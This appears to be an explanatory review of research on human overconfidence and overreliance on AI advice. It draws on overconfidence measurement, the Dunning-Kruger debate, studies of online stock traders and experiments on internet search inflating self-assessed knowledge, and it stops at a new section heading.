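# Overreliance on AI advice and the illusion of competence

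## What overreliance and overconfidence are, and how they are measured

Overreliance on AI advice means accepting an assistant's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. The illusion of competence is the belief that one is more able than one is. Some researchers think people acquire this belief from work they have done with a machine's help. The assistant may be a chatbot that answers exam questions or a program that recommends shares. In either case, a person gets advice, decides what to do with it, and forms an opinion of the result, which is partly her own work and partly the machine's.

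Psychologists had names and measures for most of these errors before chatbots existed. They studied overconfidence in people taking quizzes, metacognition (the ability to judge one's own thinking) in memory experiments, and automation bias (the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking the evidence oneself). The measures matter because different errors can look the same to an observer. A user who confidently hands in a wrong answer may overestimate her own ability, overestimate the machine's, or have no idea how she did and guess high.

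### Four things a user can be wrong about

Unaided ability is how well a person does the task without the assistant, and assisted performance is how well the two do it together. A user can misjudge either of these, as well as how well the assistant would do alone. She can also be more or less confident that a particular answer on the screen is correct.

Someone can misjudge one of these without misjudging another. A person can know how weak they are at statistics and still overrate the program they use for it. They can also be right about the program in general but wrong to trust its answer to a particular question. In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a synthesis of research on AI and self-assessment, Koch (2026) points out that two people can turn in the same work with very different levels of understanding, and so differ in how likely they are to spot an error or manage without the assistant.

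Overconfidence can even accompany too little reliance on AI. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, studied 249 people, and by Koch's account those who overestimated their own competence tended to discount AI recommendations they should have accepted. People who think they are better than the AI have a reason to overrule it. Evidence that AI users are overconfident in themselves is therefore not enough to show that they over-rely on AI, and may suggest that they rely on it too little.

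Experimenters can separate the four beliefs only by asking about each one. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had people solve law-school reasoning problems with a chatbot. They asked them to estimate their score with the AI, their score without it and the AI's score on its own, and to rate their confidence in every answer.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

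In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) found that the research literature used "overconfidence" in three different senses.

Overestimation is thinking one scored higher than one did. It is measured as estimated score minus actual score, so a student who believes she got five quiz questions right when she got three has overestimated by two. About 64% of the empirical studies dealt with overestimation.

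Overplacement is thinking one ranks higher than one does. Here the arithmetic needs a correction, because some people really are better than others and make no mistake in believing it. Moore and Healy therefore take the lead a person thinks she has over someone else and subtract the lead she actually has:

overplacement = (own estimated score − other's estimated score) − (own actual score − other's actual score)

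Overprecision is thinking one knows a quantity more exactly than one does. Researchers usually ask for a range that the person is 90% sure contains the true value, collect many such ranges, and count how many contain the true value. If only half do, the ranges were too narrow.

These forms of overconfidence do not always occur together. Moore and Healy gave 82 students 18 ten-question quizzes each, some easy, some medium and some very hard, and paid them for accurately guessing their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant. On the hard quizzes, the students averaged 0.71 right answers and thought they had 1.50, an overestimation of 0.79, but they underplaced themselves by 1.36 points. On the easy quizzes, they underestimated their scores by 0.22 and overplaced themselves by 0.48. Only overprecision appeared at every level of difficulty. The students were 90.5% confident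 in ranges that contained the true score 73.1% of the time.

Their explanation needs no vanity. After a quiz, a person has an impression of how it went, but the impression is vague, so she blends it with what she expected beforehand:

estimate = w × prior expectation + (1 − w) × impression

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and grows as the impression gets vaguer. Someone who expected to score 5, did terribly and had the impression that she scored 1 will estimate her score at about 2. Her guess is sensible, even though it is an overestimate. She knows less about how other people did, so her estimate of their scores stays closer to 5, and she concludes that they beat her. On an easy quiz, both errors reverse, and people underestimate their own scores and conclude that they beat others.

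The formula predicts that a person who expects an AI assistant to perform very well, and who never sees a graded result, will keep giving high estimates of their joint score regardless of how she rates her own ability. An inflated estimate of assisted performance can therefore come from expectations of the assistant alone.

### Calibration and discrimination

Users badly need a sense of where the mistakes are, which total scores leave out. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, distinguish two qualities of a person's confidence. Calibration is how closely people's estimates of their performance match their actual performance. Discrimination, which Fleming and Lau call metacognitive sensitivity, is the ability to feel surer of one's right answers than of one's wrong ones.

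Calibration is again usually measured by subtraction, either estimated score minus actual score or average confidence minus the percentage correct. For discrimination, researchers often use the area under the ROC curve (receiver operating characteristic, a term from signal detection). To draw the curve, they pick a level of confidence, say 80%, and work out what share of the right answers and what share of the wrong answers lie above it. They repeat this for other levels and plot each pair of shares. The area under the curve is the chance that a person was surer of a randomly chosen right answer than of a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means her confidence carries no information about which answers are right, and 1 means she was surer of every right answer than of any wrong one.

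Fleming and Lau give the example of a woman who answers 60% of a quiz correctly and rates every right answer as 90% likely to be right and every wrong answer as 80% likely. Her average confidence is 86%, which is 26 points above her accuracy, so she is badly calibrated. But she is more confident in every right answer than in any wrong one, so she would know exactly which answers to look up.

A single overall self-rating ("how many did you get right?") cannot measure discrimination, because a large gap between the rating and the actual score may reflect either a habit of giving high ratings or an inability to recognize one's errors. The area under the curve also has a limitation: it tends to rise when a task gets easier, even if a person's ability to judge their own answers has not changed. To allow for this, researchers estimate metacognitive efficiency, the share of the information behind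 a person's answers that is also reflected in their confidence. A value of 0.7 means that 30% of that information is not reflected. The correction matters for any comparison of people with and without an assistant, since the assistant usually changes how many answers are right.

### Reliance rates and a worked example

Measuring reliance requires two rates because users can make two kinds of mistake. The overreliance rate is the share of the assistant's wrong answers that the user accepts, and the under-reliance rate is the share of its right answers that the user rejects.

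Suppose Ana answers 20 questions with an assistant that is right on 14 of them. She rejects 2 of its right answers and corrects 1 of its 6 wrong ones, so she answers 13 questions correctly. She accepts the other 5 wrong answers, so her overreliance is 5 of 6, or 83%. Her under-reliance is 2 of 14, or 14%. Her rate of agreement with the assistant, 17 of 20, does not distinguish between these two kinds of error.

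A user with a high overreliance rate may still be acting sensibly. If Ana had copied every answer, her overreliance would have been 100%, but she would have scored 14, one more than she got by thinking about the answers. For a user who cannot tell the assistant's good answers from its bad ones, copying everything may be the best policy available. The rate counts the errors a user accepted, whether or not she could have caught them.

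Suppose Ana guesses that she and the assistant scored 17 together and that she would have scored 12 alone, though her true unaided score is 10. She also guesses, correctly, that the assistant alone would score 14. Ben, a second invented user with the same true scores, also guesses 17 for the joint result but divides the credit differently.

| | True score | Ana's guess | Ana's error | Ben's guess | Ben's error |
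|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User and assistant together | 13 | 17 | +4 | 17 | +4 |
| User alone | 10 | 12 | +2 | 10 | 0 |
| Assistant alone | 14 | 14 | 0 | 17 | +3 |

Researchers who asked only about the joint score would find that Ana and Ben both overestimated it by 4 points. But Ana has an illusion of competence, because she thinks her judgment added 3 points to what the assistant could do alone, when it lowered the score by 1. Ben knows his own level precisely but overrates the assistant.

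Their confidence in individual answers can differ too. Suppose Ana says she is 85% sure of each of her 20 answers, which agrees with her guess of 17 and gives an area under the curve of 0.5. Suppose Ben says 92% for each of his 13 right answers and 72% for each of his 7 wrong ones. His average is also 85%, so he is just as overconfident overall, but his area under the curve is 1. With ten spare minutes, Ben could find all his mistakes by rechecking the seven answers he is least sure of, but Ana's ratings would not help her choose which answers to recheck.

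### The Dunning-Kruger effect and the statistical objection

Popular accounts of AI and overconfidence rely heavily on the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that the people who do worst on a test overestimate themselves most. The effect comes from *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999). In one of the paper's four studies, 45 Cornell students took a 20-question logical reasoning test. The bottom quarter averaged 9.6 correct answers but estimated 14.2, while the top quarter averaged 16.9 but estimated 14.0. Across all the students, the average estimate was 13.3, close to the average score of 12.9.

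Kruger and Dunning attribute the pattern to a double burden. Writing a grammatical sentence takes the same knowledge as recognizing an ungrammatical one, so people who lack that knowledge make mistakes and also fail to notice them.

The guesses hardly vary, from 14.2 at the bottom to 14.0 at the top, so nearly all of the famous gap comes from the scores. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When two measurements are only loosely related, people who are extreme on one will, on average, be less extreme on the other. If people are sorted by test score, the worst scorers' guesses are bound to be closer to the middle than their scores are.

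If a computer gives each of a thousand imaginary people a random test rank from 1 to 100 and, independently, a random guess about that rank, high and low scorers will be equally ignorant of how they did. The bottom quarter will have an average rank of about 12.5 and an average guess of about 50, so they "overestimate" by 37.5 points, and the top quarter "underestimate" by the same amount. Real people also tend to rate themselves above average. If all the guesses are raised so that they average 61, as the Cornell students' guesses about their test rank did, the errors become +48.5 at the bottom and −26.5 at the top. Kruger and Dunning observed about +50 and −18, so random guesses plus a little general optimism reproduce most of the pattern in their graph.

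Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, Unaware, or Both?*, made this argument using data from real test-takers. The lopsided pattern went away once they removed either the regression or the general tendency to rate oneself above average. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, add that test scores have a floor and a ceiling, so a student who scores near 100 has more room to guess too low than too high, and the reverse is true near 0. They modelled the exam predictions of 665 students in Moscow as the true grade plus random error, kept within those limits, and reproduced the familiar curve without a psychological explanation.

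Kruger and Dunning conceded that regression "virtually guarantees" the result, but argued that regression alone would make the top quarter as wrong as the bottom. A general tendency for people to overrate themselves, combined with regression, would explain why the bottom quarter was further off. Two other findings are better evidence for their account, because regression predicts neither. When students marked other people's grammar tests, the weak students' marks tracked the true scores less closely than the strong students' did (an average correlation of 0.37 against 0.66). And a short training in logic, given to half of another group after the test, helped poor performers see how badly they had done. The training result perhaps shows less than it seems to, since a person who has just learned the right method can go back and mark her own paper. It shows that people need knowledge to spot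 their errors, but not that the unskilled are worse at weighing the knowledge they have.

McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, tested that last possibility. They ranked the skill of 151 people on one batch of visual reasoning puzzles and measured their errors of self-estimation on another, so that bad luck on the first batch could not distort the second measure. The Dunning-Kruger pattern still appeared. Weak performers discriminated less well between their right and wrong answers, but their metacognitive efficiency was no lower than anyone else's, and they were less confident than strong performers. Their confidence averaged about 2.3 on a four-point scale, roughly what the best performers gave on the puzzles they got wrong. Differences in self-knowledge did not produce the pattern and, if anything, slightly reduced it.

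The dispute continues. Hiller (2023), for instance, argues that one prominent result against the effect, from a study of self-rated intelligence, probably came from how the researchers recoded people's answers. Still, the graph alone can no longer support the claim that incompetent people are especially unaware of their incompetence. If an AI assistant raises the weakest scores toward the strongest and everyone's guesses about their own performance stay the same, the graph's slope will flatten even if nobody has learned anything about their own ability.

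### Three views of the error

Researchers disagree about whether AI users overestimate themselves or the machine. One view is that access to a powerful tool inflates people's confidence in themselves, as online trading seems to have done to private investors in the 1990s. If so, most users should look like Ana. Another view is that users misjudge the machine and not themselves, in which case they should look like Ben. Others hold that experience teaches people what the tool does for them, so both errors should shrink with practice. Researchers also disagree about whether a feeling of control contributes to users' confidence.

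## The view that easy access makes people overconfident: records of online stock traders

In the 1990s, private investors in the United States began placing orders by computer instead of phoning a broker. Between 1995 and mid-2000 they opened 12.5 million online accounts. Trading became cheaper and quicker, and investors could look up vast amounts of financial data. The finance researchers Brad Barber and Terrance Odean used brokerage records to argue that these changes made investors overconfident and cost them money.

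If they are right, other powerful tools may also make people overconfident. An online account lets people act on their opinions about shares but doesn't improve those opinions, so any extra confidence it gives them is unjustified.

### What frequent trading costs

Barber and Odean (2000), in *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth*, studied 66,465 households with accounts at a large discount broker between 1991 and 1996. The market returned 17.9% a year over the period, while the average household earned 16.4% and the households that traded most earned 11.4%.

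Barber and Odean measured trading by turnover, the share of a portfolio that an investor buys and sells in a given period. The average household turned over 75% of its shares a year. Dorn and Sengmueller (2007) report in *Trading as Entertainment* that the most active fifth turned over more than 250%, and that the most and least active fifths earned similar returns before trading costs. So the busy households were not noticeably worse at picking shares, but they paid more in trading costs.

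The costs add up in a simple way. To replace one holding with another, an investor pays commission on the sale and on the purchase. She also loses the bid-ask spread, the gap between the price at which she can sell a share and the higher price at which she can buy it. Together these make up the cost of a round trip, and she pays it once for each time she turns over her portfolio:

net return ≈ gross return − turnover × cost of a round trip

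The 2000 figures give a rough estimate of that cost. The most active households earned 5 percentage points less than the average household and turned over their portfolios about 1.75 more times a year. If both groups' shares did equally well before costs, a round trip cost about 5 ÷ 1.75, or 2.9% of the money moved. On that assumption, both groups earned about 18.5% before costs. The average household, which turned over its portfolio 0.75 times a year, lost about 2.1 points to costs, while the most active households, which did so 2.5 times a year, lost about 7.1 points.

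Trading costs more than many investors would guess, because commissions are only the visible part. *Overconfident*, a magazine article by Odean and Barber about their research, describes an investor who sells $13,000 of one stock and buys another. At $30 per trade and a spread of 1%, she pays $190. If she moves to a broker who charges $8, her commissions fall by 73%, but her total costs fall by only 23%, to $146. The stocks that investors bought also tended to do about 2% worse over the next year than the ones they sold. If hers do the same, she loses another $260, which brings her total cost to $406 even with the cheaper broker.

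The example also points to a reason other than overconfidence for trading too much online. A person who looks only at the commission will think trading has become nearly free, and so will misjudge the cost of using the tool.

The pattern continued after the telephone era. *All Guts, No Glory*, a study of 16,831 customers of an internet broker between May 1999 and March 2002, also found that turnover hurt performance because of fees.

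### Men, women and the investors who went online

Barber and Odean reason that a speculative trade pays only if the new share beats the old one by more than the cost of switching, so people who keep making losing trades probably overrate their information or skill. But high turnover does not prove overconfidence, so to test this explanation they needed two groups that differed in confidence.

In *Boys will be Boys*, Barber and Odean (2001) compared men and women because psychologists had found that men are more overconfident in areas such as finance. They therefore expected men to trade more and lose more by it. Across over 35,000 households from February 1991 to January 1997, men traded 45% more than women. They calculated that trading lowered men's net returns by 2.65 percentage points a year and women's by 1.72. The difference in trading was larger among single people, at 67%.

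*Online Investors* (Barber and Odean, 2002) followed 1,607 investors who moved from telephone to online trading. They beat the market by more than 2% a year before the move and trailed it by more than 3% a year afterwards. After moving online, they also traded about one-third more, and their speculative trading nearly doubled.

Lower costs could explain the increase in trading without overconfidence, since people sensibly do more of something when it gets cheaper. The fall in returns is harder to explain that way. *Does Online Trading Change Investor Behavior?* (2002), a companion article on the same group, reports that with small trades included, the average round-trip commission fell from 5.1% to 3.4% and the average spread from 1.2% to 0.9%, which lowered the total from 6.3% to 4.3%. At the new rates, an investor who traded a third more would have spent slightly less on costs than before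 (4.3 × 1.33 = 5.7), so she should have ended up a little better off.

The switchers did worse partly because their stock picks got worse. Before they went online, the shares they bought outperformed the shares they sold by 0.29 percentage points a month, a difference that could be due to chance. Afterwards, the shares they bought underperformed those they sold by 0.31 points a month, which was statistically significant. In the 2000 paper, by contrast, costs accounted for most of the underperformance.

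The averages also don't show how unevenly people responded. The median switcher's turnover rose by only 1.4%, while a quarter of the households raised theirs by 35% or more and a tenth by at least 109%. If going online made these investors overconfident, most of them hardly traded more as a result.

### How access could become overconfidence

Barber and Odean suggest three ways that easy access could lead people to trade more. One is self-attribution bias, which is crediting successes to one's own skill and blaming failures on circumstances. The investors who switched to online trading had just earned exceptional returns, and in this account they took those returns as proof of skill and wanted to trade more.

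The investors' good returns before they switched to online trading gave them little reason to trade more. *Does Online Trading Change Investor Behavior?* compares their actual returns with what they would have earned by leaving their portfolios alone from the start of each year. Before the switch, the difference was practically zero. Their gains came from shares they already held when the study began, and their trades since then had added practically nothing. They may still have used skill in choosing those earlier shares.

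Gervais and Odean put this bias into a mathematical model in 2001, which Barber, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Fast or Slow*, summarize. Investors start out not knowing how able they are and infer it from their results, but they give their successes too much weight. The consequences can be surprising. Take an invented investor who thinks it equally likely that she is skilled, and picks winners 60% of the time, or ordinary, and picks them 50% of the time. She makes ten picks, of which four succeed and six fail. Correct reasoning multiplies the odds that she is skilled by 0.6/0.5 for every success and by 0.4/0.5 for every failure:

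1.2⁴ × 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.54, which is a probability of about 35%

If she counts every success twice, she gets

1.2⁸ × 0.8⁶ ≈ 1.13, which is a probability of about 53%

She has failed more often than she has succeeded, and she now thinks more highly of herself than when she began.

People can develop an illusion of knowledge without any early success. They grow more confident as they get more information, even though their judgments are no more accurate. *The Internet and the Investor* (Barber and Odean, 2001) gives the example of a gambler who knows who built a roulette wheel, what it is made of and where the ball landed on every earlier spin, but still has no idea where it will land next. The paper cites an estimate that every online investor had free access to over three billion pieces of financial data. Investors who already had a favourite share could find arguments for it and a chatroom full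 of people who agreed.

Barber and Odean's remaining explanation for online investors' overconfidence is the illusion of control, in which people expect more success than the odds warrant because they chose, practised or took part. An online investor picks the shares and places the order herself, so Barber and Odean think she is likely to confuse control over which shares she owns with control over what they will earn. Brokers encouraged this confusion, and one advertised that online investing "is about control".

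All three routes are plausible and fit the switchers' records. Barber and Odean couldn't distinguish between them because they had records of what the switchers bought and sold, but not of what the switchers thought of themselves.

### Do overconfident investors trade more?

Across 13 surveys from around the same time, cited in *Does Online Trading Change Investor Behavior?*, the average investor expected her own portfolio to return 15% over the next year and the market to return 13%. Investors as a group can hardly beat the market by two percentage points, so this looks like overplacement. But the surveys don't show whether the optimists were the ones who traded.

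Glaser and Weber (2007), in *Overconfidence and trading volume*, invited roughly 3,000 customers of an online broker to fill in a questionnaire and matched the answers of 215 of them to their trades. Investors who thought they were above average in skill or past performance traded more, although their past performance had not been above average. Overprecision, measured as miscalibration, had no relation to trading volume.

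This result fits poorly with most economic models of overconfident trading, which assume overprecision. In this sample, the people who traded more were those who overrated their rank. Overrating one's rank is closer to an illusion of competence, so the finding supports the view that investors overrate themselves but undermines the usual model of how they do so.

This result is not strong, though. Only about 7% of the customers replied, and Dorn and Sengmueller note that in an earlier version of the study, none of nine measures of overconfidence helped explain differences in turnover across the full sample. In that version, the link with feeling above average appeared only after the most aggressive traders were excluded.

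Finnish military records avoid the problem of who answers surveys, because Finnish men take a psychological test when they enter compulsory service, usually at 19 or 20. One of its scales measures self-confidence. Grinblatt and Keloharju (2009), in *Sensation Seeking, Overconfidence, and Trading Activity*, combined these scores with tax, driving and share-trading records. They used regression to remove the part of each man's self-confidence that his competence could explain, and treated the rest as overconfidence. The more overconfident men made more trades between July 1997 and November 2002, even after controlling for income, wealth, age, occupation and other factors. But overconfidence had no detectable relation to turnover, the measure Barber and Odean use. Grinblatt and Keloharju say noise in their measurements may explain this.

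Most of the men took the test many years before the trades, so a lucky run on the stock market could not have inflated their scores, as it could in a survey of traders. But the study cannot show that access to a tool inflates confidence, because an online brokerage account did not cause the overconfidence measured at 19. The survey evidence supports a link from confidence to trading, but leaves open whether going online raises confidence.

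### Trading because it is fun

Grinblatt and Keloharju also tested a rival explanation, a taste for thrills. Men trade more than women, but they also drive faster and gamble more, so the 2001 comparison of men and women may have measured that taste instead of overconfidence. The researchers used speeding convictions to measure it. Finnish fines for serious offences rise with income, so speeding is expensive even for the rich. People with more tickets traded more, and the number of tickets was barely correlated with the overconfidence scores. According to press coverage quoted in *Buy, hold, and slow down too!* (2008), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, turnover rose 11% with each additional ticket.

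Dorn and Sengmueller surveyed more than 1,000 clients of a German discount broker and compared their answers with their trades from January 1995 to May 2000. Clients who said they enjoyed investing, or agreed with statements such as "Games are only fun when money is involved", turned over their portfolios at about twice the rate of others. The result held when they controlled for gender and for survey measures of overconfidence, which themselves explained little. Enjoyment made little difference to trades with an ordinary purpose, such as regular saving, as one would expect if enjoyment drives the optional trades.

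Barber and colleagues cite research showing that individual investors in Taiwan traded less after the country introduced a national lottery. This suggests that overconfidence was not their only motive for trading, because buying a lottery ticket doesn't change how skilled people think they are at trading shares.

Entertainment is a serious alternative to overconfidence as an explanation, because people who trade for fun would also trade more once trading is a click away. They may know that it costs them money, as golf does. The two motives can also work together, since someone who enjoys trading has a motive to believe she is good at it. We can't tell from the records how many of the extra trades come from each, so I would not treat high turnover alone as a measure of anyone's confidence.

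### Did the technology change the investors?

The 1,607 switchers may have gone online because they already planned to trade more. Their returns before the switch were also unusually high, and would probably have regressed toward the mean even if they had kept trading by telephone.

*Does Online Trading Change Investor Behavior?* addresses these objections with two comparisons. The first is between the switchers and households with accounts of similar size. The switchers' net monthly performance fell by 0.21 to 0.26 percentage points more than the other households' did, depending on the measure of returns. That is about 2.5 to 3 points a year, well below the headline swing of more than five. The second comparison uses households that had earned similar returns in the 12 months before the switch, and the results were much the same. So a good year, and the self-attribution that may follow it,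 cannot fully explain what happened to the switchers.

However, investors matched on past returns may still differ in how much they plan to trade. Barber and Odean concede that the successful investors most prone to self-attribution may be the ones who go online, because they expect to trade more. Evidence from company pension plans has a similar weakness. Turnover rose by 50% at firms that gave employees web access to their retirement accounts, but did not rise like this at other firms. Employees did not choose whether to have the website, which reduces the problem, but their employers may have introduced it because they expected more demand for trading. Barber and Odean call the two studies strongly suggestive but say that neither can prove the internet causes more trading.

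Kalda, Loos and colleagues (2021), in *Smart(Phone) Investing?*, made a better comparison, between trades that the same person made in the same month by phone and by other means. They had records from two German banks for over 18,000 clients who used the banks' smartphone apps between 2010 and 2017. The records showed the device used for each trade.

People bought riskier assets when they traded on their phones. They were more likely to buy lottery-type shares, which are cheap and volatile and have a small chance of a large gain. The increase was equal to 67% of the average probability of buying one. The probability of buying one of the past year's biggest winners rose by 8.7 percentage points, and the probability of buying one of its biggest losers rose by 6.6 points. The assets people bought by phone later earned less for the risk involved.

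Investors do not seem to have simply moved to their phones the risky trades they would otherwise have made on other devices. Kalda and colleagues tested this using one bank's app, which launched at different times for iPhone and Android users. After the launch, investors' purchases on other devices became, if anything, riskier too. The phone effect lasted up to seven years after a client first used the app, and it was stronger among less experienced investors.

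This is good evidence that a tool can change what people do, but weaker evidence that it does so by making them overconfident. An investor's general opinion of her own skill is presumably the same on her phone as on her computer in any given month, so it cannot explain why she trades differently on the two. Kalda and colleagues favour the explanation that phones encourage quick, intuitive decisions. The effect was stronger after the exchanges had closed and did not depend on screen size. The spread of risky buying to other devices might reflect growing confidence, but it might equally be a habit.

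### What day traders learn from losses

If easy access makes people overconfident, losing money should teach them to be less confident. Barber and colleagues looked for such learning among day traders, who buy and sell the same share within a day, using records of every trade on the Taiwan Stock Exchange from 1992 to 2006.

Of the people who had day traded on at least ten days, 44% were still day trading a year later and 24% after two years. Traders who had lost nearly 0.9% a day after costs were 72% more likely to quit at any given time than those who had made a small profit, while those who had lost between 0.25% and 0.3% a day were only 6% more likely to quit.

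Most experienced day traders who had lost money kept day trading. Among people who had day traded on 50 or more days, those who had lost money had a 95.3% chance of doing so again in the next 12 months, compared with 96.4% for those who had made money. Traders with at least ten days' experience and a record of losses accounted for 72% of all day-trading volume.

Some economists argue that trading at a loss can be rational because a newcomer is paying to find out whether she has talent. Barber and colleagues show that this makes sense only if day traders as a whole make money over time. Suppose 21 people try day trading each year. Twenty have no skill, lose $1 and quit, while one has skill and earns $1 a year for ten years. Together they lose $20 and gain $10, so the average newcomer can expect to lose about 48 cents over her career and should stay out. In Taiwan, day traders as a whole lost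 money after costs in each of the 15 years.

The losers who persisted may have given their successes too much weight, or started with such high hopes that they stayed optimistic through years of losses. Some may have enjoyed trading enough to accept losing money. Barber and colleagues cannot fully separate these explanations, and they also cite Finnish research in which investors did improve with experience. Still, day traders see within hours how much they have made or lost, and many kept trading despite their losses. Practice with a tool does not reliably correct people's view of their own ability, even when feedback is quick and mistakes cost them money.

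### Four predictions for people who use AI

If AI assistants affect their users as online trading is supposed to have affected investors, people who get an assistant should become more confident in their own judgment. Their estimates of what they could do alone should rise by more than their unaided ability does. A higher estimate of the joint score, like Ben's, would not be enough to show this effect. The stock-market evidence is also weakest on this point, since none of these studies measured investors' confidence before and after they went online.

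If easy access to AI advice makes people overconfident, we would also expect users to take on more tasks, make more decisions and ask other people for advice less often. Some of this would be sensible, just as some extra trading is sensible when trades become cheaper, so researchers would need to check whether the extra decisions were worth making.

Their results should get worse, as the switchers' returns did. This prediction is the hardest to apply to AI advice, because an online broker did not choose anyone's shares, whereas an assistant can supply better answers than the user's own. That help may outweigh the harm from the user's overconfidence. The prediction is most likely to hold where the assistant offers little advantage. Elsewhere, a sign of overconfidence is that a user overrules good advice and scores below what the assistant would have scored alone, as Ana did.

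Finally, people whose first few tasks with an assistant go well should gain more confidence in themselves, and act on it more, than people whose first tasks go badly. Experimenters can test this more cleanly than Barber and Odean could, by choosing at random who gets the easy tasks first. Good early results also give people a reason to trust the assistant, so experimenters would need to measure that trust too.

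## The view that users take borrowed knowledge for their own

Barber and Odean could only infer investors' opinions of themselves from how they traded. Psychologists who study search engines have asked people directly, and they suggest another way a tool can inflate self-confidence: a person gets an answer from the tool, forgets where it came from, and counts it as something she knew. This can happen without any early success or feeling of control.

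An AI user who made this mistake would credit herself with some of the assistant's work, like Ana, the invented user who overrated her unaided score.

### What people think they know after a search

Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015), in *Searching for Explanations*, ran nine experiments on people who looked things up online. In the first, according to Pacific Standard's *Searching the Internet Creates an Illusion of Knowledge*, about 200 Americans answered four questions such as "How does a zipper work?" Half looked up the answers, and the rest used no outside sources. Everyone then rated how well they could answer questions on unrelated topics, such as American history. The people who had searched gave themselves higher ratings.

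The difference remained when Fisher and colleagues controlled for the time people spent and what they read. Some participants might have thought they were being asked what they could explain with the internet's help, so in another experiment the researchers told participants that more brain activity meant better explanations, then asked how active their brains would be while they answered. Those who had searched the internet expected more activity than those who had not.

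Searching raised people's ratings of their own knowledge even when they found no answers. They had found no facts to mistake for their own, so they seem to have confused having access to information with knowing it.

*People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (Ward, 2021) reports eight experiments with 1,917 people, using general-knowledge quizzes. People who answered ten questions with Google rated their own memory higher afterwards than people who had worked without it. They also predicted higher scores on a second quiz, to be taken without Google, but did no better than the others. *People attribute information they found online to their own memory* (Sanchez, 2022) describes each of the eight experiments.

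In another experiment, Ward told some people who had worked without Google that they got eight of the ten questions right, regardless of their real score. Those who believed it were about as confident in their memory as the Google users. This suggests that Google users take a good score as a sign of a good memory, much as they would if they had earned it without help. But the comparison is imperfect, because people with a high opinion of their memory were probably more likely to believe the false score.

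Ward's last experiment was the most direct test of whether people lose track of sources. Participants answered 50 questions from memory, with Google, or with a link to the relevant Wikipedia page. They then saw those questions again, mixed with 20 new ones, and said whether they had answered each from their own knowledge or from the internet. Google users made more mistakes than Wikipedia users and more often said they had known something they had found online. Ward attributes this to the text surrounding the answer on a Wikipedia page, which reminds readers that the answer came from somewhere else.

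### Does searching raise confidence, or does a hard quiz lower it?

Most of these results compare people who searched with people who did not. A difference between the groups can arise because searching raises people's estimates of their own knowledge or because answering without searching lowers them. *The influence of general knowledge test performance on self-ratings* reports two experiments in which a hard quiz led people to lower their estimates of their own knowledge, intelligence and memory. Ward's comparison group may have lowered their estimates for the same reason.

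Suppose everyone would rate their memory at 60 out of 100 before a quiz. Those who take it unaided discover how little they know and drop to 50, while those who use Google stay at 60. The Google users end up 10 points more confident than the others, though nobody's confidence has risen. The second quiz doesn't settle the matter either. If two groups predict different scores and then do equally well, at least one group was wrong, but the difference between their predictions doesn't show which.

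Several of Ward's other results fit this explanation. When the questions were easy, Google made no difference to people's self-ratings, and people who can answer unaided have no reason to think less of themselves. When Ward made people write down an answer before searching, they rated themselves lower than people who simply searched. When he delayed the search results by 25 seconds, Google users were no more confident than people without Google. In both cases, people had a chance to notice that they did not know the answer.

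So Google may sustain people's overconfidence partly by keeping them from seeing evidence that would have lowered their opinion of themselves. That overconfidence would already have existed, whereas Barber and Odean think that online access creates new confidence.

*Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) compares people who searched for explanations with people who read the same explanations without searching. This largely avoids the problem of comparing searchers with people who had to struggle through the questions unaided. Across four experiments, the searchers rated their ability to explain things higher, so something about searching does seem to raise confidence. *Searching for Information in the Digital Age*, a Duke University dissertation, proposes that people infer what they know from cues, and that the effect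 of a search therefore depends on which cues they meet.

Ease is an obvious candidate for such a cue, because finding an answer quickly and smoothly feels like remembering it. Flanagin and Lew (2022), in *Individual Inferences in Web-Based Information Environments*, tested this with 178 people and 15 trivia questions of medium difficulty. One group searched immediately. A second had to think for six seconds before searching. A third answered all the questions before looking any of them up, with "I really don't know the answer" as an option. If ease drives confidence, confidence should have been highest in the first group, lower in the second, and lowest in the third.

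They found only part of that pattern. People who answered first rated their thinking ability lower, found the questions harder and expected to do worse on a future quiz. But the six-second pause made no difference to any of these judgments. People's ratings of their own memory did not differ reliably between the groups either, although memory was what Ward's Google users had overrated. The study also differed from Ward's in that all three groups eventually searched, so it is a partial replication at best. The results suggest that committing to an answer matters more than a slightly slower search.

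A tool that raises everyone's self-rating will make some people's ratings more accurate. In another of Flanagin and Lew's studies, the most competent people tended to underestimate their performance, and access to web information removed that tendency.

### Why delay and choice matter

Fisher and Oppenheimer (2021), in *Harder Than You Think*, studied when people fail to notice how much they rely on outside help. They ran eight experiments with 2,440 people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Two experiments tested semantic memory (general knowledge), two tested episodic memory (particular events), and four tested problem solving. Across these tasks, people were better calibrated when help came after a delay or when they had to actively choose to get it.

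The timing of help affects what a person finds out about her own ability, but it should make little difference to her confidence if help inflates confidence simply by raising scores. Suppose she is solving an anagram. If the first three letters of the solution appear immediately, she solves it and cannot tell whether she would have managed alone. If they appear after a minute, she has already spent that minute failing. Having to ask for the letters has much the same effect as the delay, because she must first decide that she is stuck.

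On this reading, people misjudge themselves because they lack evidence of what they would have done unaided, so they go by the result they got with help. That would also explain why Ward's participants became less confident when they wrote an answer first or waited 25 seconds. Flanagin and Lew's six-second pause may have been too short for people to try to answer and fail.

The objection about hard quizzes is also weaker against Fisher and Oppenheimer's result. The delay improved calibration, which means it brought people's estimates closer to the truth and did not just discourage them.

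Eliseev and Marsh's finding that people grow more confident when they do the searching themselves may seem to conflict with the benefit of active choice. But people who decide to ask for help can probably infer from that decision that they needed it, which they can't do when they are instructed to search. If so, a chatbot that answers only on request should mislead its users less than one that completes their sentences as they type. Someone who asks it everything out of habit would lose that advantage.

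### Forgetting which ideas came from the chatbot

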